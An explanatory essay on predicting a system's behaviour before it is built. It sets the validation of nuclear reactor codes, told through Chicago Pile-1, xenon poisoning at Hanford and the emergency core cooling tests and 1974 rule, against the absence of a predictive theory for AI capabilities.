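# Predicting a system before it is built: validated reactor safety models and the missing theory of AI capabilities

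## What it means to predict a system's behaviour before building it

Engineers calculate a nuclear reactor's power, its temperatures and the course of its possible accidents before anyone starts it, using computer codes that model the neutrons in the core and the flow of cooling water. They have checked those codes against experiments, and they base the reactor's safety margins on the results. Developers of artificial intelligence have no comparable theory for working out, before they train a model, what it will be able to do, or how much more it will do after further training or with better ways of using it. The difference may be less sharp than this, because some reactor predictions failed and some AI predictions proved correct. The nine cases that follow, four from reactor engineering and five from AI, test how far the difference holds.

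### A water-cooled reactor in one picture

A water-cooled nuclear reactor has a tank of water with thousands of thin metal tubes standing upright in it, each filled with uranium pellets. Pumps drive the water past the tubes, and the water carries away their heat to make steam for a turbine. The processes that matter for safety happen mostly among the neutrons inside the tubes or at the tubes' surface, where hot metal meets water.

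The heat comes from fission. When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it usually splits, releasing heat and two or three new neutrons. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's training text *The Fission Process and Heat Production*, uranium-235 absorbs slow neutrons more readily than fast ones, and the cooling water also slows the neutrons. Losing the water therefore weakens the chain reaction as well as the cooling.

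Many neutrons never cause another fission, because they leak out of the core or some other material absorbs them. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. When k is 1, the chain reaction just sustains itself, and engineers call the reactor critical. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*, a US Department of Energy textbook, notes that k = 1 requires only one neutron per fission, on average, to split another nucleus. "Critical" does not imply danger or a particular power level. Bernard notes in *22.05 Reactor Physics*, his MIT lecture notes, that a reactor can be critical with ten neutrons or with ten billion. Operators change k mainly by sliding control rods, which absorb neutrons, into or out of the core.

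How fast the power changes is another matter. After m generations a population of neutrons has grown by a factor of k multiplied by itself m times, so at k = 1.001 a thousand generations multiply it by about 2.7. Most neutrons appear at the instant of fission and cause the next fission about 0.00005 seconds later. If all of them did so, those thousand generations would pass in a twentieth of a second, and nobody could control the machine. But about 0.65% of the neutrons come late, from the radioactive decay of certain fission fragments, with an average delay of 12.5 seconds. A Department of Energy handbook works out the effect in its chapter *Generation Time*:

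0.9935 × 0.00005 s + 0.0065 × 12.5 s ≈ 0.0813 s

With that average, a thousand generations take about eighty seconds. These delayed neutrons make a reactor controllable, but once k exceeds 1 by more than the delayed fraction, the prompt neutrons can multiply without them. In an example from an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) training page, which leaves out the delayed neutrons, k exceeds 1 by 0.012 and the power would rise almost 500 million times in a tenth of a second.

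Shutting the reactor down means inserting the control rods fully, which takes two to four seconds. This stops the chain reaction, but the fission fragments keep decaying and producing heat, which operators cannot switch off. According to another handbook chapter, *Decay Heat*, this decay heat starts at roughly 7% of the earlier power and falls to about 2% within the first hour and 1% within the first day. A reactor that was producing 1,000 megawatts of heat still produces about 70 megawatts just after shutdown.

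The metal tubes are the fuel's cladding, and they help keep the radioactive fragments out of the water. At full power their surface is at about 650°F (340°C), and according to the NRC, damage can begin at 1,800°F (980°C). The NRC's *Loss of coolant accident (LOCA)* explains that in such an accident, water rushes out through a breach faster than the plant can replace it, and the cladding may heat up until it melts. Losing the water also stops the chain reaction in a reactor of this type, so the danger comes largely from decay heat and heat already stored in the fuel. The outcome depends on whether emergency water reaches the tubes in time. Engineers judge the severity of the accident chiefly by the peak cladding temperature, the highest temperature the tubes reach, on which regulators set a legal limit.

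### Laws, correlations and trends

Neutronics, one of the two kinds of calculation used to predict a reactor's behaviour, deals with how neutrons multiply, move and are absorbed by materials. Bernard quotes the physicist Allan Henry, who stated the problem as finding, for a known mixture of materials, how many neutrons are at each place at each moment, with what energy and in what direction. The answer determines the rate of every nuclear reaction and the power at every point. One way to get it, the Monte Carlo method, traces simulated neutrons one after another through a detailed model of the core, choosing the outcome of each collision at random, until the averages settle.

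Thermal-hydraulics deals with heat and the flow of coolant, including boiling. Warmer water is less dense and slows neutrons less well, so more of them leak out and the power drops. Steam bubbles have the same effect, but stronger. Because the power also sets the water's temperature, engineers have to solve for both together.

These codes contain more than one kind of knowledge. *Inverse Uncertainty Quantification by Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling* (Wang, Wu and Kozlowski, 2023) describes TRACE, a code for heat and coolant flow in reactors, as six conservation equations plus a set of formulas that complete them. The conservation equations are laws derived from theory. Energy is conserved in pipes of any size, so an engineer can rely on such a law in a reactor that nobody has built.

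The formulas that complete the conservation equations are correlations, which are fitted to experimental measurements. For example, the heat that passes from a hot tube to boiling water depends on bubbles, films and droplets whose behaviour is too intricate to calculate from first principles. Experimenters therefore heat a tube, vary the pressure and the flow, and fit a formula to what they measure. The formula may be very accurate under the conditions of the experiment. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Inverse Uncertainty Quantification of Physical Model Parameters*, point out that when a code applies it under other conditions, the user no longer knows how accurate it is. The conservation equations cannot be solved without these correlations, so a reactor code's predictions are only partly deduced from physics.

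An extrapolated trend is an even weaker basis for prediction than a correlation. Someone plots the performance of existing systems against their size or date and extends the line to the next system. A correlation comes from experiments that deliberately varied the conditions, and an engineer can choose to stay within the range they covered. That isn't possible with a trend when the next system is larger than all earlier ones, because it lies outside the range of the data.

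AI's "scaling laws" fall between these. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error or task score to its size, its data or the computation used to train it. Despite the name, nobody derived the working formulas from a theory of what models can do. Researchers train a series of small models and fit a curve to the results, as they would for a correlation. They then extend the curve to a model far larger than any in the series, as they would with a trend.

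### How engineers earn confidence in a calculation

Verification means checking that a code solves its equations correctly. A verified code can still make wrong predictions, because its equations may leave out something that happens in the reactor. Validation means checking the code's predictions against measurements over a stated range of conditions, which is called its validated range.

The IAEA's *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), a guide to safety calculations, recommends validating a code against four types of test:

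- basic tests, which are simple cases, some with an exact mathematical answer;
- separate-effect tests, which isolate one phenomenon, such as the rewetting of a hot tube;
- integral tests, which reproduce most of the relevant processes at once, often in a scaled-down plant with substitute materials;
- tests and disturbances in a real power station.

The IAEA guide warns that no scaled-down facility can reproduce every phenomenon of a full-size plant, so the people validating the code have to establish which phenomena the facility reproduces correctly and make allowance for the rest. For severe accidents, where data are scarce, the guide accepts less thorough validation and relies more on verification. Reactor engineers therefore extrapolate too, but they have to say where they are doing it.

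Analysts often tune a code by adjusting its inputs and rerunning the calculation of a test until it matches the measured results. That match doesn't show that the code will predict the next test, so Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors in *Validation of computer codes and calculation methods* (2024) that tests used for tuning should be kept out of the validation set. A pre-test calculation is a stricter check because analysts finish it before the experiment takes place and can't tune it to the results. In a blind calculation, they usually work after the experiment, from its measured starting conditions but without its results. In a double-blind calculation, they also have no previous experience of modelling the facility.

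Engineers need all this to judge the safety margin, which is the difference between the value of a quantity and either the value at which damage is expected or the legal limit. Suppose a calculation gives a peak cladding temperature of 1,500°F in some accident, and damage is expected at 1,800°F. The margin is 300 degrees, but if the calculation could be off by 400 degrees, that margin gives little assurance that damage will be avoided. Engineers deal with this either by building pessimistic assumptions into the calculation or by making a best-estimate calculation, which is meant to be realistic, and stating its uncertainty separately.

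They also look for cliff edges, where a small change in some condition abruptly puts the plant in a much worse state. They usually do this by varying the important inputs and rerunning the calculation. Cliff edges make extrapolation especially unreliable, because measurements taken before the edge may show no sign of it.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a network of simple computing units, connected by numbers called weights or parameters that set how strongly one unit affects the next. A large model has many billions of weights. An algorithm sets them, rather than a person. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes, developers feed the network an immense collection of examples, and the algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes.

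The first and usually largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. It reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Its prediction error, the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, averaged over many pieces. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6, and certainty in the right answer gives zero. How far training lowers the average loss depends on the number of parameters, the amount and quality of the data, and the computation, meaning the total arithmetic the chips perform.

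According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer would therefore like to know beforehand what the system will be able to do.

In post-training, which follows, developers may train the model further on worked examples of a task, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. People can judge the outputs, or an automatic check can in mathematics and programming. Even after the model's weights are fixed, its performance depends on how it is used. It may solve more problems if it writes out intermediate steps, or if its users give it a web browser and software for keeping track of a plan. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, through these methods or additional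 training.

People want a model to answer questions or write working code, rather than to have a low loss for its own sake. Researchers call these uses downstream tasks and measure performance on them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. A lower loss does not always mean a higher benchmark score, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. A fall of a few hundredths might come from better spelling, wider knowledge or a new grasp of algebra, and the loss alone does not distinguish them. Benchmark scores can also mislead. If the test questions were in the training data, a high score is about as informative as a reactor code's agreement with the experiment used to tune it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a further "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world.

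A forecast that starts from a training budget has to go from computation to loss, from loss to benchmark score, from the bare model's score to its score after post-training and elicitation, and from there to performance on real work. An accurate prediction at one step does not guarantee an accurate prediction at the next. A reactor designer also chains calculations together, but starts from a known arrangement of fuel, metal and water and has equations linking that arrangement to its behaviour. An AI developer has no trained weights to examine before training, and although every weight can be read afterwards, no one has equations that derive the model's abilities from them.

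### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to a reactor and to a language model.

1. What quantity did people predict? A correct value of k leaves the peak cladding temperature open, and a correct loss leaves open whether the model can write a working program.

2. From what evidence did they predict it? It may be a law, a correlation, a trend or a mixture, and the mixture matters, since a code full of sound physics can owe its answer to one fitted formula. It also matters whether the forecasters had already used the result they were supposed to be predicting.

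3. How far outside the tested range did the prediction reach? Sometimes a number will do, such as a thousandfold increase in training computation. Sometimes the distance is one of kind, because the new system does something that none of the tested ones did, and then a small numerical step can be a long way.

4. How did the prediction compare with the result? A fair comparison needs a prediction on record before the result, preferably with its uncertainty. For reactor accidents there may be no direct result at all. Nobody breaks the main pipe of a working power station to check a calculation, and the comparison has to run through experiments on something smaller.

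## The first reactors: Chicago Pile-1 and Hanford's B Reactor

Physicists predicted how big the first nuclear reactor had to be by testing smaller versions that could not sustain a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built the reactor, Chicago Pile-1 (CP-1), in a squash court at the University of Chicago in November 1942 by stacking graphite bricks and uranium lumps. The graphite slowed the neutrons, as water does in a modern power reactor, and the pile had no cooling. Its main purpose was to show that a chain reaction could sustain itself, which required a pile big enough for the multiplication factor, k, to reach 1.

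Fermi gives the number of smaller piles as thirty in *Fermi on Chicago Pile-1*, while *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020), a survey of about ninety piles from six countries, counts 29. The first, at Columbia University in the spring of 1942, had a k of about 0.87. Its uranium oxide was packed in iron cans, and the group attributed losses of a few per cent each to the iron and to impurities in the oxide. They removed the cans, pressed the oxide into solid lumps and heated the lumps to drive off moisture, which raised k to about 0.918. That summer, with very pure oxide, they raised k above 1 for the first time.

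### From a small pile to an infinite lattice

These values of k describe a pile of infinite size, so they can be above 1 even when the actual pile cannot run. Neutrons escape through a real pile's surface, and a small pile has a lot of surface for its volume. The group therefore distinguished k∞, the value for an endlessly repeating lattice of uranium and graphite, from the effective k, which allows for leakage. No neutron can escape an endless lattice, so k∞ depends only on the materials and their spacing. The effective k must reach 1 for a real pile to run.

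They measured k∞ with exponential experiments. They built a column of the lattice about eight feet square and ten feet high, with neutron sources near the bottom, and placed indium foils at several heights. Indium becomes radioactive when it absorbs neutrons, so the foils' radioactivity showed how many neutrons there were at each height. The number falls exponentially with height because neutrons escape through the sides, but fissions in the uranium replace some of them. *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile* (2008) explains that k∞ is above 1 if the number falls more slowly than it would from leakage alone.

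The formula appears in Fermi (1952), *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, the group's report on the pile, which the US government declassified in 1951:

k∞ = 1 + L² × (2π²/a² − 1/b²)

Here a is the effective width of the column, b is the height over which the number of neutrons falls by a factor of about 2.7, and L is a measure of how far a neutron travels before something absorbs it. The term with a accounts for leakage through the sides. One column, made of uranium oxide and graphite from the Speer company, had a = 256.9 cm, b = 62.74 cm and L² = 712 cm². If k∞ had been exactly 1, b would have been 57.8 cm. The measured b was about 5 cm larger, which gives a k∞ of 1.032.

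A purer graphite raised this to 1.039. For uranium metal the group arrived at 1.07, though less directly. They had too little metal for a whole column, so they put four layers of it into an oxide column and worked out its k∞ from the change. (Reed lists this pile at 1.09, but Fermi's report has 1.07.)

*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the atomic bomb project (reproduced by Atomic Archive), sets out the assumptions needed to apply these numbers to a finite pile. The group had to assume that the columns gave the right k∞. They also had to average over the different lattices, because they had only six tons of metal and put it in the middle, with oxide around it and the poorer graphite towards the outside. Material in the middle counts for more than its share of the volume, because neutrons are densest there. Finally, they had to calculate the leakage from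 a pile that was not quite a sphere. A sphere of radius R is critical when the surplus, k∞ − 1, equals π²L²/R².

Fermi checked the column measurements after the pile had run. The finished pile had an effective radius of 355 cm, which implied an average k∞ of about 1.054. The column measurements, averaged over the materials actually used, gave a value about 0.003 or 0.004 lower, which would have implied a critical radius of about 367 cm, an error of 3%. The agreement is very good, but Fermi already knew which bricks had gone where when he made the comparison, so it tests the physics and isn't a forecast recorded in advance.

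Chicago Pile-1 became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Nitrogen absorbs a few neutrons, so the group had built the pile inside a tent of rubberised balloon cloth that they could seal and pump the air out of if k proved too low, but they never needed to.

These estimates were pessimistic about whether the pile would work, but they understated the danger to the people in the room, because a builder who trusts such an estimate reaches the critical size sooner than expected.

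### Finding the critical layer

So the group also measured the pile as they built it. Every night they left an indium foil as close as possible to the pile's effective centre, and in the morning they measured its radioactivity, A, in counts per minute. They didn't need to add a neutron source, because uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously. They then calculated an effective radius, R, for the unfinished pile, divided R² by A, and plotted the result against the number of layers. The pile would become critical at the number of layers where the curve reached zero.

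The reason lies in what happens to a single neutron in a pile that cannot yet sustain itself. It leaves k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after, and so on, and the total is

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

where k is the effective value. This comes to 10 when k is 0.9, to 100 when k is 0.99, and grows without limit as k approaches 1. It is hard to judge by eye where a curve like that will go to infinity. Its reciprocal, 1 − k, simply falls to zero, and one can extend a line to zero with a ruler.

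The R² corrects for something else. A bigger pile would have more neutrons at its centre even if the lattice only broke even, because neutrons take longer to escape from it. In that case A would grow exactly in proportion to R², and R²/A would stay the same from layer to layer. Any fall in R²/A therefore comes from the lattice's surplus of neutrons, and it reaches zero when A would become infinite. Fermi recorded these values, among others:

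| Layers | Foil activity A (counts per minute) | Effective radius R (cm) | R²/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 128 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 225 | 229 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 308 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 332 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 344 | 9.5 |

A straight line through the first two points reaches zero near layer 49. A line through the last two reaches zero near layer 56, where Fermi put the critical point. Because the curve isn't quite straight, a prediction from the early readings would have put criticality too early, which is safer than putting it too late.

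This second forecast relied much less on nuclear theory than the first. Nobody had to know how strongly any material absorbed neutrons, because the data came from the pile itself, and the last extrapolation covered only two layers. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues, 2021) notes that experimenters still use a similar method when they assemble nuclear material.

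The builders laid the 57th layer, one more than they needed, during the night of 1 December. The next afternoon they removed the last of the neutron-absorbing cadmium strips that had held the reaction down, and the effective k rose to about 1.0006. According to the Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*, the pile ran for 28 minutes at about half a watt, without radiation shielding. The same history notes that official historians later called doing this in a crowded city a gamble. But John Wheeler, a theoretical physicist on the project who was away in Delaware that day, recalled in *John Wheeler's Interview (1965)*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, that he felt no particular excitement because the result seemed a straightforward extrapolation from the earlier work.

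### Why the pile was controllable

With k at 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,150 generations. If every neutron had appeared at the moment of fission, doubling would have taken about a second, assuming roughly a thousandth of a second per generation in graphite. Fermi found that the intensity doubled about once a minute, and the delayed neutrons account for the difference. With the average of 0.0813 seconds per generation given earlier, 1,150 generations take about 94 seconds, which is close enough to what he saw.

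This made the pile almost sluggish. With one of the control strips a centimetre from its critical position, the intensity took about four hours to respond. An operator held the power steady by occasionally moving the strip a centimetre or two, mainly to compensate for changes in atmospheric pressure. Wheeler said in the 1965 interview that physicists had had no right to expect delayed neutrons before experiments revealed them.

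Delayed neutrons would have stopped slowing the growth of the pile's chain reaction once k exceeded 1 by about 0.0065. CP-1's k exceeded 1 by 0.0006, less than a tenth of that limit. The difference is small in absolute terms, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that advanced AI could cause human extinction, have used the pile as a lesson for AI developers.

Fermi's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the nightly measurements mattered. If the group had completed a full sphere of the pile's greatest radius, 388 cm, with the same average materials, the reduced leakage would have brought the effective k to about 1.008 with all the cadmium out, which is past the limit. But well before the critical layer, the group had inserted cadmium strips, any one of which could hold the pile below critical. They took the strips out once a day, with precautions, to check their progress. For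 the start-up they added an automatic control rod and a weighted emergency rod on a rope, and a squad stood by to flood the pile with a cadmium solution. They trusted the forecast but took these precautions so that a moderate error in it would not hurt anyone.

### Xenon at Hanford

The American government wanted reactors to make plutonium for bombs. The chemical company DuPont built the first full-scale one, the B Reactor, at Hanford in Washington state. Like CP-1, it was a graphite pile, but river water flowed through the aluminium tubes that held its uranium. It was designed to run at 250 megawatts. CP-1 had never gone above about 200 watts, and the X-10 reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the most powerful before Hanford, had reached four megawatts.

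The prediction of k was accurate again at Hanford. S. George Bankoff, who took part in the project, writes in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* (2004) that the designers calculated how much fuel the reactor needed from the measured absorption of every material in it, and that the figure was nearly right. He called this a triumph because all the measurements came from experiments at or close to zero power.

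According to the Department of Energy's *The B Reactor National Historic Landmark*, the reactor became critical at 10:48 p.m. on 26 September 1944. Within hours its power began to fall, although no one had shut it down, and the chain reaction stopped. Some hours later the reactor recovered by itself. In his 1965 interview, Wheeler said people at the site had suspected several causes, including water that had leaked into the graphite and later drained out, boron from the river that had settled on the tubes, and nitrogen from the air in the graphite's pores.

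Wheeler, who had been writing memoranda about possible neutron absorbers, worked out the cause from the timing. The trouble had taken hours to develop, so fission was probably producing a harmless substance that decayed into the absorber over hours. Since the trouble cleared up after the shutdown, the absorber itself also had to decay within hours. He searched a chart of radioactive materials for such a pair and found iodine-135 and xenon-135. Fermi then used their lifetimes to calculate how far the operators would have had to move the control rods, and his results matched the readings.

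DOE's *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* gives modern figures for the decay chain. About 6% of fissions produce tellurium-135, which decays to iodine-135 with a half-life of 19 seconds. The iodine absorbs few neutrons and decays to xenon-135 with a half-life of 6.57 hours. Xenon-135 has a half-life of 9.10 hours and absorbs neutrons more strongly than anything the designers knew of. Only about 0.3% of fissions produce it directly.

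Why had no earlier reactor died in this way? A xenon nucleus can disappear by decaying, which costs no neutron, or by absorbing one. The share that absorb a neutron is

σφ / (σφ + λ)

where σ is the xenon's cross-section (the size of the target it presents to a neutron), φ is the flow of neutrons through each square centimetre per second, and λ is the rate of decay. At half a watt φ is so small that practically all the xenon decays first. With DOE's figures the two fates become equally likely at about eight trillion neutrons per square centimetre per second. At still higher flows nearly every xenon nucleus takes a neutron, and the loss levels off at about six neutrons for every hundred fissions. A hundred fissions release between 200 and 300 neutrons, so the loss approaches 2 or 3% of the total. That may not sound like much. But the chemist Dale Babcock, who worked on the design for DuPont,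 recalled in *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, that the reactor's entire reserve of k was about 2%.

Babcock also remembered why the designers had not expected it. Physicists measure cross-sections in barns, and the largest then known was about 50,000. Wheeler had calculated that the reactor could tolerate fission products of up to about 150,000 barns, three times that figure. Babcock recalled a value of 3.5 million for xenon-135. The modern value is lower, 2.6 million according to DOE and 2.75 million in the University of Liverpool's *Reactor poisons* (1999), but still about 17 times Wheeler's limit. Wheeler had asked the right question and calculated the right threshold, but he wrongly assumed that an unmeasured nucleus would resemble the measured ones.

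Before the war, Chien-Shiung Wu and Emilio Segrè had identified two radioactive isotopes of xenon among the products of uranium fission. *Scientific Spirit of Chien-Shiung Wu* (2025) says their data played an important part in diagnosing the B Reactor's xenon poisoning.

An earlier warning may have been possible too. Babcock and Wheeler had gone to Oak Ridge to see whether X-10's behaviour after starting and stopping showed any sign of an absorber. The operators had not calibrated their instruments for that kind of measurement, and the two men got no answer. Babcock could have insisted, but he decided not to make enemies of people he had to work with. More than forty years later, he still didn't know whether he had made the right choice.

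### The extra fuel tubes

The operators responded by loading more fuel. As in Chicago, a larger loaded core loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, and this offset some of the neutrons lost to xenon. They could add the fuel only because the reactor had 2,004 tubes, a third more than the 1,500 of an earlier design. By Bankoff's account, the first additions only slowed the decline in power, and for a while nobody knew whether more fuel could overcome the effect of the unknown absorber. The power held steady with about 1,950 tubes loaded, which would have left fewer than sixty empty.

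Nobody chose the number 2,004 with xenon in mind. Babcock remembered arguing for the change to DuPont's manufacturing managers on a Saturday afternoon, just before the factory was due to ship the shielding blocks that the tubes had to pass through. He said that small changes were reducing the reserve of k, such as slightly more aluminium in the tubes than planned, bigger safety rods and extra holes for instruments. The managers were only half convinced, but they agreed because the blocks' makers could do the work in about a week.

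The participants disagree about who deserves credit. In *George Graves's Interview*, also in the museum's collection, the assistant technical director of DuPont's project spoke of mythology. He recalled that the Chicago physicists asked for extra tubes because their latest calculations required them, and that he and his superior, Crawford Greenewalt, insisted on keeping a further 10% reserve against mishaps in general. Wheeler gave Graves the main credit and put the spare space at about 25%. In *John Wheeler's Interview (1986)*, another of the museum's interviews, he added that Graves's questions had prompted much of his own work on absorbers. Bankoff instead credited Hood Worthington, the head of the design effort, who he said had ordered a one-third margin because chemical engineers normally did so. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* credits DuPont's engineers as a group and reports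 that some scientists had complained that they were too cautious.

Most of these accounts are memories from decades later, and their numbers conflict. The motives they give are easier to reconcile. Wheeler had foreseen that some fission product might absorb too many neutrons, and the engineers wanted a margin for whatever might go wrong. No one in these accounts predicted xenon-135's effect on the reactor.

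They also differ on how close the project came to failure. Graves believed the reactor would not have run without the reserve, and Wheeler thought a replacement would have taken months. Babcock thought the reactor would still have worked at reduced power, making perhaps 100 grams of plutonium a day instead of the planned 250. His version makes physical sense because xenon absorbs fewer neutrons at lower power. It also fits his recollection that the extra tubes added only about a tenth of a per cent to k, which would hardly have been enough to make an inoperable reactor run.

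Either way, the margin covered an error that the designers could not have estimated. They had measured k near zero power, where the xenon effect was too weak to notice, so measuring more carefully under those conditions would not have revealed it. Spare tubes could compensate for thick aluminium or an unknown isotope equally well, whereas a correction for a particular fault would have covered only that fault. But nobody could say beforehand whether a margin of a third was enough.

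Once the designers knew the cause, they could include xenon in the calculation as another absorber. Reed records that the B Reactor reached full power in February 1945, and that Hanford's next two reactors started with all their tubes loaded.

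## Emergency core cooling: Semiscale, the 1974 rule and LOFT

Hanford's operators found their designers' error by running the reactor, and the spare tubes let them correct it. For a loss-of-coolant accident, engineers had only calculations and small-scale experiments, and in the 1960s neither kept up with the size of the reactors US utilities were ordering.

### Bigger reactors and a weaker last defence

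Jersey Central Power and Light ordered the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in 1963. By the time it started up in 1969, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, describe how manufacturers scaled up their designs when utilities had only operated plants of about 200 megawatts or less. People in the industry called this "design by extrapolation". Manufacturers had scaled up coal-fired plants the same way since the early 1950s, and until the mid-1960s it had seemed to work.

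The AEC had relied on the containment building, the heavy shell around the reactor, to hold in the radioactivity if the fuel melted. But a bigger core produces more decay heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged their containments in proportion. In 1967 a task force told the AEC that a meltdown was improbable, but that molten fuel could breach the containment if emergency cooling failed. The public's protection now depended mainly on the emergency core cooling system, the tanks, pumps and pipes that put water back into a reactor after a leak. Nobody had tested such a system in a reactor that was losing its coolant. Edson Case, director of the AEC's division of reactor standards, said that year that engineers could extrapolate data from existing plants to larger ones, but he asked how much confidence anyone could place in the result.

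The AEC intended to find out with the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a small working reactor in Idaho in which researchers would stage the accident. Walker (1992) traces the delays in *Containing the Atom*, a history of American nuclear regulation. The contractor, Phillips Petroleum, had planned the first tests with nuclear fuel for 1971. In 1967 the AEC changed the project's purpose, which meant redesigning the equipment. It also complained of poor management and imposed strict quality standards. Meanwhile it was moving money to the fast breeder, a different type of reactor, and its yearly spending on water-cooled reactor safety fell from more than $30 million to about $23 million. The first nuclear test took place in December 1978.

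The manufacturers did not think they needed the results. Theodore Rockwell, who led an industry task force on the subject, complained that the AEC was studying accidents that had only a remote chance of happening.

### The water that never reached the core

While construction of LOFT dragged on, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary experiments on a rig called Semiscale. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *1968 Semiscale Blowdown Tests*, engineers built it to check computer models of how coolant behaves when a pipe breaks. It had a pressure vessel, a single loop of piping with a pump and a steam generator, and a bundle of electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. Olson's *Semiscale Blowdown and Emergency Core Cooling (ECC) Project Test Report* (1972) describes 120 heater rods with a heated length of nine inches and a total power of about 1.5 megawatts. By comparison, the fuel in a nuclear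 power station is 144 inches long.

For each test, the operators spent eight to ten hours bringing the pressurized water up to temperature, then burst a metal disc in a side pipe. Water and steam rushed out and the pressure collapsed within a minute, a stage of the accident that engineers call the blowdown. As the pressure fell, a valve opened and an accumulator, a tank of water with compressed nitrogen above it, emptied into the vessel. Power stations have accumulators too, because these tanks work without pumps or electricity.

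The researchers ran four tests with emergency water in November and December 1970. About 90% of the water flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

Olson's report covers three tests, 848 to 850, that the researchers designed to find out why this kept happening. They suspected the nitrogen, which in earlier tests had followed the water into the vessel and might have blown it out. In test 848 they shut off most of the nitrogen, but the vessel still lost its water. For test 849 they also fitted a bypass around a low point in the piping, where trapped water might have let pressure build up, but this made no difference. Test 850 repeated test 848 without any emergency water, for comparison.

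The measurements from test 848 suggested that steam had kept the emergency water from reaching the heaters. When the accumulator opened, nine seconds after the break, the vessel had already lost about 90% of its contents. Steam flowing down through the core and out of the break swept most of the new water along with it. Over the next ten seconds about 55 pounds of water went in, but the amount in the vessel stayed at around 25 pounds. As the steam flow slackened, water collected at the bottom until it blocked the steam's way out. Pressure then built up behind the water and pushed it down, the steam escaped, and the water surged back, about twice a second. Soon after the accumulator had emptied, these pulses drove out nearly all the collected water. The vessel never held more than about 75 pounds of water during the injection, too little to reach even the bottom of the heaters, and the rods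 were about as hot as they were without emergency water.

Olson warned that the differences between the rig and a large reactor "make invalid any direct extrapolation" of the results. The researchers called parts of the rig a "core" and a "steam generator" out of habit, but had never meant them as scale models. The rig's single loop was a particularly important difference, because power stations have two to four loops, which give emergency water other ways into the vessel when one pipe breaks.

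The tests could not show that emergency cooling would fail in a power station. But the AEC's confidence that it would work there rested on the analysts' methods, which had not predicted what happened in the rig. A scientist who worked on the experiments told a reporter that the team felt fairly sure it could flood a real core, but that "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have".

### Interim rules and public hearings

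Eleven nuclear plants were running in the United States at the time, and the AEC had more than fifty applications under review. The agency first tried to keep the results private, but the *Washington Post* published them in May 1971.

Experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory raised further concerns, about the zirconium alloy that manufacturers used for cladding. The manufacturers held that the cladding tubes would survive below 2,700°F. Oak Ridge's researchers found that the metal became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or after 35 minutes at 1,950°F. They also found that hot tubes might swell by more than 100%, whereas industry tests had suggested 60% at most. Swollen tubes could block the cooling water.

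In June 1971 the AEC issued interim criteria, before its own task force had finished examining the computer codes. Calculated cladding temperatures could not exceed 2,300°F, and no more than 1% of the cladding could react chemically with water or steam. Because of the Semiscale results, analysts also had to assume that emergency water would bypass the core for as long as the blowdown lasted, which removed between a quarter and a third of the supply from their calculations. In effect the criteria limited how much heat a reactor could produce. The expected cuts in power ranged from 2% at Indian Point II, near New York, to 7 or 8% at two reactors at Turkey Point in Florida.

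The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology, attacked the criteria, arguing that 2,300°F was too high and that the codes were not good enough to predict how emergency cooling would perform. Some government scientists privately shared these doubts. William Cottrell, who ran the nuclear safety programme at Oak Ridge, told the AEC that his staff were not sure the limit would prevent brittleness under all conditions. The AEC's regulatory staff pointed to other experiments that had matched predictions, such as tests of core sprays, and to the harsh assumptions they already imposed. They also believed that further research would soon settle the question. Both sides accepted that the evidence had gaps but disagreed about whether plants should run while researchers filled them.

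In December 1971 the board considering a licence for Indian Point II said it did not know enough about emergency cooling to grant one. The same argument could now delay every plant in turn, so the AEC decided to address it in a single set of public hearings, which ran from January 1972 into 1973. The Union of Concerned Scientists, representing a coalition of citizens' groups, cross-examined experts from the AEC, the laboratories and the manufacturers.

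### What the 1974 rule requires

The AEC published its final rule in January 1974. It is section 50.46 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, usually written 10 CFR 50.46, and it limits three calculated results of a loss-of-coolant accident:

- the peak cladding temperature may not exceed 2,200°F (about 1,204°C);
- oxidation may not consume more than 17% of the cladding's original thickness at any point;
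- the hydrogen produced may not exceed 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.

The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and the plant must be able to cool it for as long as decay heat lasts.

The three limits concern a reaction in which hot zirconium takes oxygen from steam, leaving a brittle oxide on the metal and releasing hydrogen and heat. The reaction speeds up as the metal gets hotter, so above a certain temperature its own heat can begin to drive it. The temperature limit keeps the cladding below that point. The oxidation limit accounts for time, because Oak Ridge had found that a long spell at a lower temperature could do as much harm as a short one at a higher temperature.

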